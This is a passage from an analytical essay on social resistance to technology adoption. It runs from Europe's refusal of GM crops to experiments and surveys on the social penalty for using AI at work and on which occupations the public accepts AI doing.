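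The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) products from 1998 to 2004. Regulators then resumed approvals and required a label on food containing more than 0.9 percent of an approved GM ingredient. Manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban GM cultivation without showing any risk to health or the environment, and 19 of the 28 member states did so for all or part of their territory. Farmers in the EU still grow just one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

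This refusal was partly on principle. In an experimental auction in Grenoble, Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux offered people food they could actually buy (*Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?*, 2004). About 35 percent refused GM products at any price, 42 percent would buy them if they were cheap enough, and the rest did not mind. Nearly two thirds were therefore potential customers, but hardly any shop served them. A supermarket could replace GM soy at little cost without losing customers, whereas keeping it might have driven away a third of them.

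The refusal of GM food outlasted the scare for several reasons. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers, so shoppers lost almost nothing by avoiding them. Labels showed campaigners which products to target. With no GM food to buy, people could not get used to it the way San Franciscans got used to Waymo. Governments could also keep refusing GM crops without having to win the argument again each year.

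Europe's refusal of genetically modified (GM) crops was also narrower than it looks. Europe imports tens of millions of tons of soy a year to feed animals, most of it GM, and the meat, milk and eggs from those animals carry no GM label. Spanish farmers, who lose a lot of maize to a moth that is a lesser problem further north, plant GM maize on roughly a third of their maize land. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules.

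Adoption of a visible product that gave its buyers little stayed near zero for almost thirty years, while hidden use of the same technology became routine. Customers could push firms toward the same split with AI agents. A firm might advertise that people answer its phones while using agents to process claims.

### How long adoption usually takes

Six cases are a poor basis for a forecast, but *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. It measures the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. The lag averaged 45 years and varied greatly between countries.

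Comin and Hobijn estimate that adoption lags shrink by 4.3 years with each later decade of invention. The telephone took about half a century to reach the average country, and the internet took less than ten years. The trend can't continue for long, since a century of it would take 43 years off a 45-year lag. Part of it may be an artifact, because in 2003 the slowest adopters of the newest technologies were not yet in the data.

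For AI these lags are mostly over, since people in most countries could open a chatbot within months of its release. The remaining differences are in how widely and deeply people use it. Comin and Martí Mestieri found, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), that poor countries have been catching up in when they receive new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. On the S-curve, adoption now starts earlier everywhere, but the ceiling $K$ has not converged across countries. Fast arrival is therefore weak evidence of a high ceiling.

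The averages include every brake at once, so they can't show how much of the 45 years came from social resistance.

### Which technologies get remembered

All 15 technologies that Comin and Hobijn studied succeeded, as did nearly everything on Waymo's list of automation that people once doubted and now trust, such as parking assistance. Waymo sells driverless rides, so it has an obvious reason to pick successes. Historians also tend to favor successes, though less strongly, because technologies that disappear leave few users or records. Food irradiation, for example, kills bacteria effectively, but shoppers have largely avoided it for decades and few people write about it.

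Suppose that 100 technologies met serious public resistance, of which 60 eventually spread and 40 died. If historians wrote about half of the survivors and a tenth of the failures, readers would find 30 successes and 4 failures. Resistance would seem to lose

$$\frac{30}{30 + 4} \approx 88\%$$

of the time, when it really lost 60 percent of the time.

A second bias makes resistance look more common than it is, because people retell stories of resistance and rarely mention the thousands of machines that offices installed without complaint. In 1930, for example, the US Senate voted to remove the new dial telephones from its side of the Capitol because senators resented having to do the operator's work. People still tell that story, although the senators soon accepted a choice of phones and AT&T kept converting its exchanges to dial.

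In the historical record, the first bias makes resistance seem less likely to succeed than it is, and the second makes it seem more common than it is. An unbiased sample would have to start from a list made while the technologies were new, such as patent records or a trade-fair catalog, and follow every item on it, including those since forgotten.

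## Experiments on how people judge those who use AI

Experiments can separate disapproval of a technology from its cost, reliability and other obstacles to adoption, which the histories of elevators and telephones can't do. Researchers show people the same piece of work, tell a randomly chosen group that its author used AI, and compare the ratings. Most such experiments have found that people give lower ratings when they are told AI was used. Far fewer have tested whether this makes anyone use AI less.

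### Expected and actual disapproval

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) describes four experiments with 4,439 participants. The researchers preregistered all four, fixing their hypotheses and methods in advance. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to say which tool they had used.

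The second experiment showed that these fears were justified. Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025) describes how 1,215 people read about an employee who had help from AI, from another source or not at all. They rated the AI user as lazier, less competent and less diligent than either of the others. The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 versions of the description, and none of these made a difference.

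In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick the candidate who never used it, while those who frequently used AI tended to pick the daily user.

The last experiment varied the task. The penalty was strongest for manual jobs such as handwriting notes, where a habit of using AI doesn't help. It disappeared for sending personalized emails, where participants thought AI users were slightly better suited to the job than people who used ordinary office software.

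Because the penalty depends on the task and on the judge's own habits, it should shrink as more people use AI for things it does well. But participants in these experiments judged strangers from short descriptions. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between people who know each other, for example when an employee long known for hard work starts using AI.

### Wedding vows, diagnoses and code

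People mind some uses of AI much more than others. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarizes six preregistered studies that Scott Claessens and colleagues ran with 3,935 British participants. Participants saw someone who used AI for a love letter, an apology or wedding vows as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even if that person finished the text alone, had a good reason for using AI and was open about it. They were far less critical of using AI for computer code or a daily schedule.

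Resistance to AI wedding vows is principle-based, because a better model would not make the groom seem more sincere. Vows are a tiny part of the economy, but some paid work resembles them. A letter of condolence from a hospital or a reference from a teacher is valuable partly because someone took the trouble to write it.

Clinicians can think less of colleagues who use AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine to read about a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when the doctor used it as the main tool for making the decision. They also rated generative AI as mildly useful for accuracy.

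Some of that drop may have been a fair assessment. The survey ran in August and September 2024, when a doctor who let a chatbot lead was taking a real risk, and that part of the penalty should fade as the tools improve. The researchers invited about 4,000 clinicians, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been the most likely to answer. Still, a doctor's reputation affects referrals, so a penalty among peers could also mean fewer patients.

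Patients react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people saw invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, so the stigma may not fade as younger generations replace older ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the penalty, since few real doctors advertise that they never use AI.

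The penalty is smaller among software engineers. For *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues showed 1,026 engineers at one technology company the same piece of Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Engineers who thought AI had helped rated the author's competence 9 percent lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

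The researchers connected this to the company's own figures. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) reports that twelve months after the company introduced an AI coding assistant, only 41 percent of its 28,698 engineers had tried it. The share was 31 percent among women and 39 percent among engineers aged 40 or over. Access was not the obstacle, since the company had preinstalled the assistant on every work device and promoted it to all staff, according to Çıtak's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025). The groups that faced the largest penalty were also the slowest to try the tool, which fits with fear of looking incompetent holding them back. But nobody varied that fear at random, so these figures can't show that it was the cause, and an in-house assistant in 2024 may not have been very good.

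### Paying to punish AI users

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to act on their disapproval of AI use rather than just give low ratings. First, workers counted emojis in five crowded grids and earned a £1 bonus if they got all five right. Some had a button that showed them an AI's correct answer. Then 491 other people, chosen to be representative of the UK, each received 40 pence. They could keep it or spend some of it to destroy a worker's bonus, with each penny spent destroying 5 pence.

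Participants destroyed on average 36 percent of the bonus of workers who had used the AI for every grid, and the more grids a worker had done with AI, the more participants destroyed. Some people destroy other people's money in such games for no reason, so not all of the 36 percent is a reaction to AI. The task also invites resentment, because counting emojis serves only to test effort and a button that does the counting looks like cheating. A customer who wants a broken boiler fixed has less reason to care how hard the plumber worked.

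Workers who said they had not used the AI fared worse than those the system showed had not used it. Participants evidently doubted the workers' claims. If the same happens in offices, people who really avoid AI will get little credit for it.

### A paid job where someone is watching

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether people change how they work when others can see their AI use. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 Americans for a half-hour job on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. After choosing an answer, the worker saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it if it differed. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

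The job paid $10, and 30 percent of the workers would be chosen for a second session at $20, based partly on scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. For a random third of workers, the specialist would see only how many pictures they finally got right. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew which group they were in and that the specialist had been told to pick the people likely to be most accurate on the same task with the same AI.

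| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Making workers' choices visible cut their reliance on the AI by about 14 percent, but they still took its side in most disagreements. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not significantly better, and the workers did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog took the private group's results and reversed 14 percent of their switches at random, accuracy fell to almost exactly the level of the visible group.

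The AI's advice raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points when its use was private and by 20.3 when it was visible, so visibility reduced the benefit by about 15 percent. In the equation from Bick and colleagues, this lowers the productivity gain $g$ but not the share of users $a$, so a company that counted users would not have noticed the loss.

Almog also tried to remove the fear by telling half the workers in the visible group that the HR specialist had been assured of their good record on the platform. They relied on the AI just as little as the rest of that group. Many said the assurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they had tried to meet by using less AI.

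Workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from one another. In a second job, 93 of them scored 20 profiles of other workers and earned more if they favored people who proved accurate. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each extra point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. Some of this penalty may be sensible, because a worker who reaches 80 percent accuracy with little help probably has sharper eyes than one who needed a lot. But the AI would also be available in the next session, so unaided eyesight should have counted for much less.

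Almog's model shows how such a penalty distorts decisions. Let $p$ be the worker's confidence in the first answer. If only accuracy counts, the worker should switch whenever $p$ is below 0.85, the AI's own accuracy. If each switch also costs 0.36 as much as a wrong answer, the worker should switch only when

$$0.85 - p > 0.36, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < 0.49$$

A worker who is 60 percent sure should therefore take the AI's advice in private and ignore it in public. When real workers disagreed with the AI, the rate at which they switched to its answer was only 8 percentage points lower in public, so they either expected a smaller penalty or were seldom between 49 and 85 percent sure.

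Workers chose a sentence to appear in their public feedback. The share who wanted it to praise their confidence in their own judgment rose from 12 to 26 percent when they thought the feedback would also reveal heavy AI use. They seem to have worried less about looking lazy than about looking unable to think for themselves.

This is stronger evidence than the rating experiments, because the workers thought they were doing an ordinary job and could lose a better-paid one. Almog thinks the effect would be larger in normal workplaces, where nobody spells out that only accuracy counts. But it could also be smaller there, because a manager sees an employee's results for months and may have asked for AI to be used. In Gallup's surveys, employees whose managers support AI use it more. The AI's suggestion appeared automatically, so the experiment can't show how many people would never have opened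 the tool.

### Hiding it

People can also respond to disapproval by using AI and denying it. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates there that Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas conducted in early 2025. About 60 percent said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90 percent of their fellow students did. The two figures can't both be right, and if 90 percent is correct, one user in three denied using AI even anonymously.

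Imas believes the true figure is close to 90 percent, partly from seeing ChatGPT open on laptops all over the lecture hall. The researchers asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, and they mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. But those students were guessing about other people. The Hechinger Report notes that students also overestimate how much their classmates drink, because heavy drinking is conspicuous, and they may overestimate AI use for the same reason.

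The Chicago students already thought that nearly everyone used AI. In Granovetter's threshold model, that belief should remove most of the reluctance, yet many apparently still felt ashamed of using it. Believing that a practice is common is therefore not enough to make it respectable, at least when professors threaten to punish it. The shame does not seem to have prevented much use either, so taking the students' own answers at face value would have meant overestimating how much stigma was slowing adoption.

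Freelancers have a particular reason to hide their AI use, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), because clients' public reviews decide whether they get more work. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas suggested that employees at companies that push AI might instead claim to use it more than they do, so surveys of workers could be wrong in either direction.

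### Is the penalty fading?

Imas expected "AI shaming" to last a short to medium time and then fade, as any shame about using calculators did. The best evidence for this comes from a study at Microsoft by Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026). In October and November 2025, 447 of the company's engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, which were labelled to show whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The mention of AI made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author. Seniority did, and identical code got lower marks when it was labelled as a junior engineer's.

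The engineers' own habits probably explain much of this. Among Microsoft's reviewers, 97.8 percent used AI to write code. In the experiment by Acar and colleagues, reviewers who had adopted the company's assistant barely penalized AI use, while the others clearly did. The table gives the penalties to competence ratings in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings spread around their average. The figures for clinicians come from the averages that Yang and colleagues published. Comparisons between such different surveys are rough.

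| Who judged | What the AI did | Penalty to competence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 2024 | Main tool for a treatment decision | 1.58 |
| Clinicians, 2024 | Checked the doctor's decision | 0.69 |
| Engineers who had not adopted AI | Helped to write code | 0.46 |
| Engineers who had adopted AI | Helped to write code | 0.02 |
| Microsoft engineers, late 2025 | Helped to write code | 0.07, too small to tell from zero |

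Suppose that these two rates for engineers hold everywhere and only the mix of reviewers changes. With 41 percent adopters, as at the company that Acar and colleagues studied, the average penalty should be

$$0.59 \times 0.46 + 0.41 \times 0.02 \approx 0.28$$

which is close to the 0.31 they found. With 97.8 percent adopters it should be

$$0.022 \times 0.46 + 0.978 \times 0.02 \approx 0.03$$

and Microsoft's result is consistent with that. The calculation assumes that using AI makes people tolerant of it. If tolerant people simply adopt first, the penalty would shrink more slowly as reluctant people follow. Microsoft is some evidence against this, since hardly anyone there is left to follow.

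The result has weaknesses. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually at ease with them. The researchers did not preregister the study or check whether each reviewer had noticed the note about AI. At least some did, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code labeled as AI-assisted, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code.

The penalty seems to have persisted outside software. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes a 2026 experiment in which the software company Atlassian gave 961 American knowledge workers identical pieces of writing and told some of them that AI had helped. Those told about the AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the author for high-profile assignments, according to Allwork.Space. Yet 94 percent of the knowledge workers Atlassian surveyed had used AI in the past month. Atlassian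 sells tools for teams that use AI, so the study is good marketing for the company, but its design is standard.

Atlassian found a penalty despite nearly universal use, which suggests that such use is not enough to end it. But "used in the past month" can mean a single question to a chatbot, while more than half of Microsoft's engineers used AI for code often or always. Writing may also be more personal than code, as the wedding vows suggest. In thirteen preregistered experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, which Butler and colleagues summarize, people who disclosed AI use also lost trust, even when AI had only proofread their work. The loss was smaller but still present among judges who liked technology.

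In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), recruiters chose between pairs of CVs. Listing AI skills improved candidates' chances overall but reduced those of graphic designers. The overall gain is compatible with a penalty for disclosing AI use, because a skill on a CV suggests what an applicant could do for the firm, whereas people who read a note about AI use on a finished report may credit the software with part of the work. In graphic design, a listed AI skill may raise the same doubt, because employers want to know whether the portfolio is the applicant's own.

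### Colleagues and repeated contact

In nearly all these experiments, participants judge a stranger once. Over months, colleagues learn whether an AI user's work is any good, which should weaken a bad first impression. But they can also act on their disapproval in ways that a rating doesn't measure. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* found that people give less help to a co-worker they judge to be dependent on AI. An employee who gets less help may then turn to AI more, which would confirm the colleagues' opinion. Nobody seems to have followed real teams for long enough to see whether that happens or whether everyone gets used to the AI use.

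### Assistants and agents

Most of the experiments describe someone who used AI as an assistant and remained the author. The few that involve more independent AI have conflicting results. Butler and colleagues report that Schilke and Reimann found people trusted an AI agent working alone more than a person who disclosed using AI for the same task, perhaps because it was unclear who had done the person's work. On that evidence, a company could lose less trust by openly giving a job to an agent than by letting staff use an assistant. But in an experiment from before large language models, Huang and colleagues found that software engineers rejected code changes more often when they were labeled as machine-made.

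When a person takes credit for a result, the penalty seems to grow with the amount of automation. Clinicians thought worse of the doctor who let AI lead than of the one who used it as a check, and participants in Niszczota and Grützner's game destroyed more money the more grids a worker had left to the AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found the same pattern in AI systems reviewing scientific papers. They did not penalize authors for AI assistance, but some penalized papers in which an agent had run the experiments, and all penalized papers that AI had produced entirely.

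A worker who supervises agents therefore probably has more to lose by admitting it than one who drafts letters with a chatbot. The results have little bearing on an agent that answers a company's phones, since no individual takes credit for those calls.

### Managers who can say no

Deploying an AI agent usually requires a manager's approval. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested what might make managers refuse. In November 2025 they randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three two-minute videos. One gave neutral facts about AI companies, another summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, and the third summarized evidence that it displaces workers.

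The video about displaced workers reduced managers' intention to adopt AI and their willingness to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average, compared with half of the neutral group. The productivity video had no significant effect overall, probably because most managers already believed its message. Before the videos, about 70 percent expected their teams to use more AI over the next year. Among managers whose teams seldom used AI, the productivity video raised willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations.

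Managers who saw the video about displacement also planned to hire fewer people, which suggests that they were not trying to protect their staff. They came to see AI as less beneficial and riskier, and these two changes explained about equal parts of their retreat from it. The video may have made them cautious about the future in general, so that they preferred to change nothing.

Managers answered minutes after watching the video, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. Their stated plans probably overstate what they went on to do, as people's plans to install contact-tracing apps did. Many managers have also read a lot about AI and jobs since the experiment, so another two-minute video would probably influence them less. Even so, news of layoffs could slow the approval of agents in firms where nobody thinks using AI is shameful.

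## Surveys of what people will let AI do

Merritt and colleagues asked managers about their own teams. Other researchers have asked the public which work AI should do at all. The public's answers are the most direct evidence of where a ceiling on adoption might lie, but they are easy to misread, because many respondents have never seen the product they are judging and will never decide whether anyone buys it.

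### Rating 940 occupations twice

*Performance or Principle* (2025), by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, comes closest to separating performance-based from principle-based resistance. It surveyed 2,357 US adults, who each rated ten occupations drawn at random from a list of 940. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), respondents read each job's official title and description, then said whether AI with its current abilities should help workers with the job's core tasks (augmentation) and whether it should take those tasks over completely (automation). They then answered again for an imagined AI that outperformed people at the same tasks for much less money. Augmentation is roughly what an AI assistant does, and automation is what an agent does when nobody approves its work.

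In 30.0 percent of occupations, most respondents supported automation with current AI. With better and cheaper AI, that rose to 58.3 percent of occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, puts support for AI as an aid at 94 to 96 percent. The paper describes this as a share of respondents, but it is probably a share of occupations, like the other two figures.

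The sample of 2,357 gives only about 25 ratings per occupation. If the public were evenly split on a job, a sample of 25 could easily show anything from 30 to 70 percent support, so chance would determine whether the job fell above or below 50 percent. Such errors tend to pull both headline figures toward 50 percent, so the true rise may be somewhat larger than reported.

Friis and Riley also measured what they call moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Respondents rated seven statements about each occupation, including that the job should stay closed to machines no matter how advanced AI becomes and that they would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing it. The average rating gives a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

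The researchers then averaged the scores for each occupation and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the ratings to see how much the average varied. They called an occupation morally repugnant for AI if the whole interval lay above 4, permissible if it lay below 4, and ambivalent if it included 4.

About 12 percent of the 940 occupations, or roughly 113, stayed off limits to AI, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. These jobs tend to involve caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking or spiritual leadership, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The jobs people were happy to hand over included clerk, data entry keyer and transportation planner.

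The 12 percent depends partly on the size of the sample. Suppose that individual scores typically lie 1.7 points from the average. With 25 raters, the interval then extends about

$$1.96 \times \frac{1.7}{\sqrt{25}} \approx 0.7$$

points on either side, so an occupation needs an average of about 4.7 to count as repugnant. More raters would narrow the intervals and move some ambivalent occupations into the off-limits group, and others into the permissible one.

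If none of the off-limits jobs is among the 58 percent, about 30 percent of occupations fall into neither group. Most people would not want AI to take over these jobs even if it were better and cheaper, but they do not clearly find the idea repugnant. These occupations are more than twice as numerous as the off-limits ones, and the survey cannot show whether people's resistance to automating them will fade.

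### When ability and acceptance don't match

Friis and Riley compare what AI can do in each occupation with how people feel about AI doing that work. They call a job a "moral friction zone" if AI can do it but people reject the idea, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. In "latent zones", such as the work of cashiers and conveyor operators, people would accept AI, but it can't yet do the job.

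Public opposition will probably slow AI more in some of these jobs than in others. Parents can complain to a school board about an AI school psychologist, and some would refuse to let their child talk to it. The public seldom learns how a bank looks for fraud, so people who find an AI fraud examiner repugnant have few ways to stop a bank from using one.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute tells business leaders that acceptance will follow as models improve. That claim goes beyond the survey, which only asked respondents to imagine that AI was better. In practice, people have to find out that it is better, and most Americans still feel uneasy about driverless cars years after the crash data began to favor them. A forecaster could use the 58 percent to estimate how much support there would be if everyone believed AI had improved, but not when that would happen.

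The percentages are also shares of occupations, not of workers or output, so clergy count as much as cashiers, though there are far more cashiers. To turn 12 percent of occupations into a ceiling on AI's economic effect, a forecaster would have to weight each occupation by its share of work, the $\omega$ in the equation from Bick and colleagues.

Occupations may also be too broad a category for measuring what people will accept. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals what they use generative AI for and why, and found that whether people accept it depends mostly on the task. One academic would use AI to find the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because it would not be her own contribution. A marketer accepted AI infographics but not AI pictures of products for sale, because customers must be able to trust them. A priest might similarly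 refuse an AI sermon but welcome help with the parish accounts, so an off-limits occupation may still contain plenty of work for agents.

### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

An average can hide strong opposition from a minority. Suppose 5 of an occupation's 25 raters give it the maximum repugnance score of 7 and the other 20 give it a 2. The average is 3, so the occupation counts as permissible even though a fifth of the raters think using AI in it is utterly wrong.

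*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, begins with an analysis of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). The researchers found that moral language was at least as common in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines and GM organisms, and that it rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Headlines reflect what editors choose to print, which may be more heated than what readers think. The comparison with GM food is also consistent with either wide use of AI or very little, since Americans eat GM food every day and Europeans can hardly buy it.

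*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of representative samples of Americans on particular uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The share who opposed a use outright ranged from 6 to 44 percent. Most opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Most also thought it would be wrong everywhere, regardless of how much AI was used.

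If just over half of the opponents object on principle, they make up at least 3 percent of the public for the least opposed use and at least 22 percent for the most opposed. Groups of that size are large enough to limit how many people adopt a technology, but not to stop it from becoming common. They could have much more influence over AI that needs everyone's agreement, such as software that records meetings.

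People who treated one use of AI as a moral issue tended to treat the others that way too. Statistically, a single underlying attitude explained their answers better than separate judgments about each use. If that is right, much the same people will refuse AI art, AI lawyers and AI companions, so a company can't assume that people who rejected one AI product will be open to the next.

The researchers also tested whether opinions predicted behavior. They invited participants back 75 or 573 days after the survey for a task in which using AI would benefit them. Each additional standard deviation in a participant's earlier moralization score was associated with 42 percent lower AI use. Few surveys of attitudes to AI have been checked against later behavior, and this is a strong link for a gap of up to 19 months. It is still a correlation, and people who disapprove of AI have probably practiced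 with it less, so they may have been slower to see how it could help them.

Moral opponents usually gave practical reasons for their opposition. The summary that Marginal Revolution quotes concludes that someone who offers three reasons against AI, each of which fails under scrutiny, is probably reacting emotionally rather than reasoning. That may be true of some people, but having several reasons is not by itself a sign of rationalization. A nurse may worry about errors, patients' privacy and her job, and if someone persuades her that errors are rare, she still has two good reasons.

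### What workers want for their own jobs

Friis and Riley's respondents mostly judged other people's work, whereas *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford, surveyed people about tasks in their own jobs. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks that they could do on a computer. They first talked about their work in a short recorded interview, and the survey prompted them to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

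The average was above 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks, which the researchers count as a positive attitude. But a 2 on this scale means that workers want automation slightly, and a 3 that they want it moderately, so a task can average below 3 without anyone objecting. Only 7.11 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.16 percent averaged 2 or less. Workers were lukewarm about automating most of their tasks, which suggests that they would neither campaign for agents nor fight them.

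The most common reason workers gave for wanting automation was that it would free time for more valuable work (69 percent of favorable ratings). Workers were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed or thought their jobs depended on, though both correlations were weak. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks got a positive rating. Several workers there wanted AI to handle the tedious parts of a project and leave the creative work to them.

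Asked how they pictured using AI in their daily work, 28.0 percent of participants expressed fear or other negative feelings. The researchers used a language model to sort these worries into topics:

| Worry | Share of those with negative feelings | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI is inaccurate or unreliable | 45.0% | 12.6% |
| AI will replace them | 23.0% | 6.4% |
| AI lacks human qualities | 16.3% | 4.6% |

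Only the last worry resembles principle-based resistance, and fewer than 5% of workers mentioned it. The true share could be much higher, because people asked how they would use AI may not mention moral objections to it.

The Stanford researchers also recruited 52 AI experts to judge what agents could do. Workers' wishes had little to do with the experts' ratings (a correlation of 0.17). The researchers sorted the tasks into four zones, two of which closely match the mismatches that Friis and Riley found:

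| | Workers want automation | Workers do not want it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | "Green light" zone | "Red light" zone (compare moral friction) |
| AI cannot yet do it | Opportunity for research (compare latent zones) | Low priority |

The experts rated the tasks in early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. Many tasks must have moved from the bottom row of the table to the top, so there are probably many more "red light" tasks now than the researchers counted.

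Workers generally wanted people to stay more involved than experts thought necessary. On a scale from H1, where the agent does everything, to H5, where it can't function without a person, workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 percent of tasks and the same level for 26.9 percent. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership. Experts mostly chose H1 for computer programmers, travel agents and proofreaders.

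Shao and colleagues read this gap as a possible source of friction. The gap may be partly a disagreement about facts, because the question was "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed". A travel agent who answers "considerable" may want to stay involved in the work, or may think the software will book the wrong flight. Doubts about the software should change with experience.

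The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the winter of 2024–25. Some of those occupations may be small, and early users of Claude included many programmers, but workers' wishes would still have been a poor guide to who used AI first.

### Agents for other people

In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, 200 US adults rated twelve scenarios in April 2026. Each scenario combined one of four situations, such as raising the alarm when an elderly parent falls, with one of three types of agent: a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a remote-controlled robot. Participants had to assume that the agent was at least as good at the task as an average person.

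Participants were more glad that a service existed for others than willing to seek it out themselves. The difference averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on the five-point scale they used, and ranged from 0.14 to 0.23 across the scenarios. Participants most wanted a chatbot that reports falls (0.71) and least wanted a remote-controlled robot that notices when they are overwhelmed with work and suggests a break (0.43).

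Some of the gap comes from lack of need rather than reluctance, since someone whose parents are healthy has no use for a fall alarm. Being glad that other people can have something they want is also a weak test of acceptance. The agents in the study only notice things and speak up, so the results provide little evidence about agents that spend money or send messages in someone's name.

People may also use AI that they would rather nobody had built. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (not) use AI?*, asked 197 people whether someone should develop a technology and, separately, whether they would use it. One hundred of them considered AI in five professions and the rest considered five health tools. The researchers scored each yes as 1 and each no as −1, so their averages convert into percentages:

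| AI in the role of | Should exist | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| Five health tools, average | 84% | 76% |

With 100 respondents, differences of 3 to 6 points could be chance, but these answers do not show the support for others that the twelve scenarios found. For four of the five professions, at least as many people said they would use the AI as said it should exist. Someone who thinks society is better off with human lawyers may still want a cheap AI lawyer after getting an eviction notice. People who rejected a use tended to argue from rules, such as by calling it inherently wrong, while those who accepted it more often weighed costs and benefits. Principled objections to a technology's existence may therefore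 stop fewer people from using it than one might expect.

People are more reluctant to use agents that act on their behalf. In an Australian survey by the research company Conjointly, 26 percent of respondents would consider using a personal AI agent and 51 percent would not. Half would not let an agent do any of ten listed tasks without checking its work. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24 percent would let an agent do at least one task unchecked but did not say they would consider using one, perhaps because they could not think what they would do with it.

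If people insist on checking everything agents do, agents could spread widely and still save little time, as in firms that follow the Wharton group's advice. When an agent drafts an order and waits for approval, its owner doesn't have to type the order but still has to decide whether to place it.

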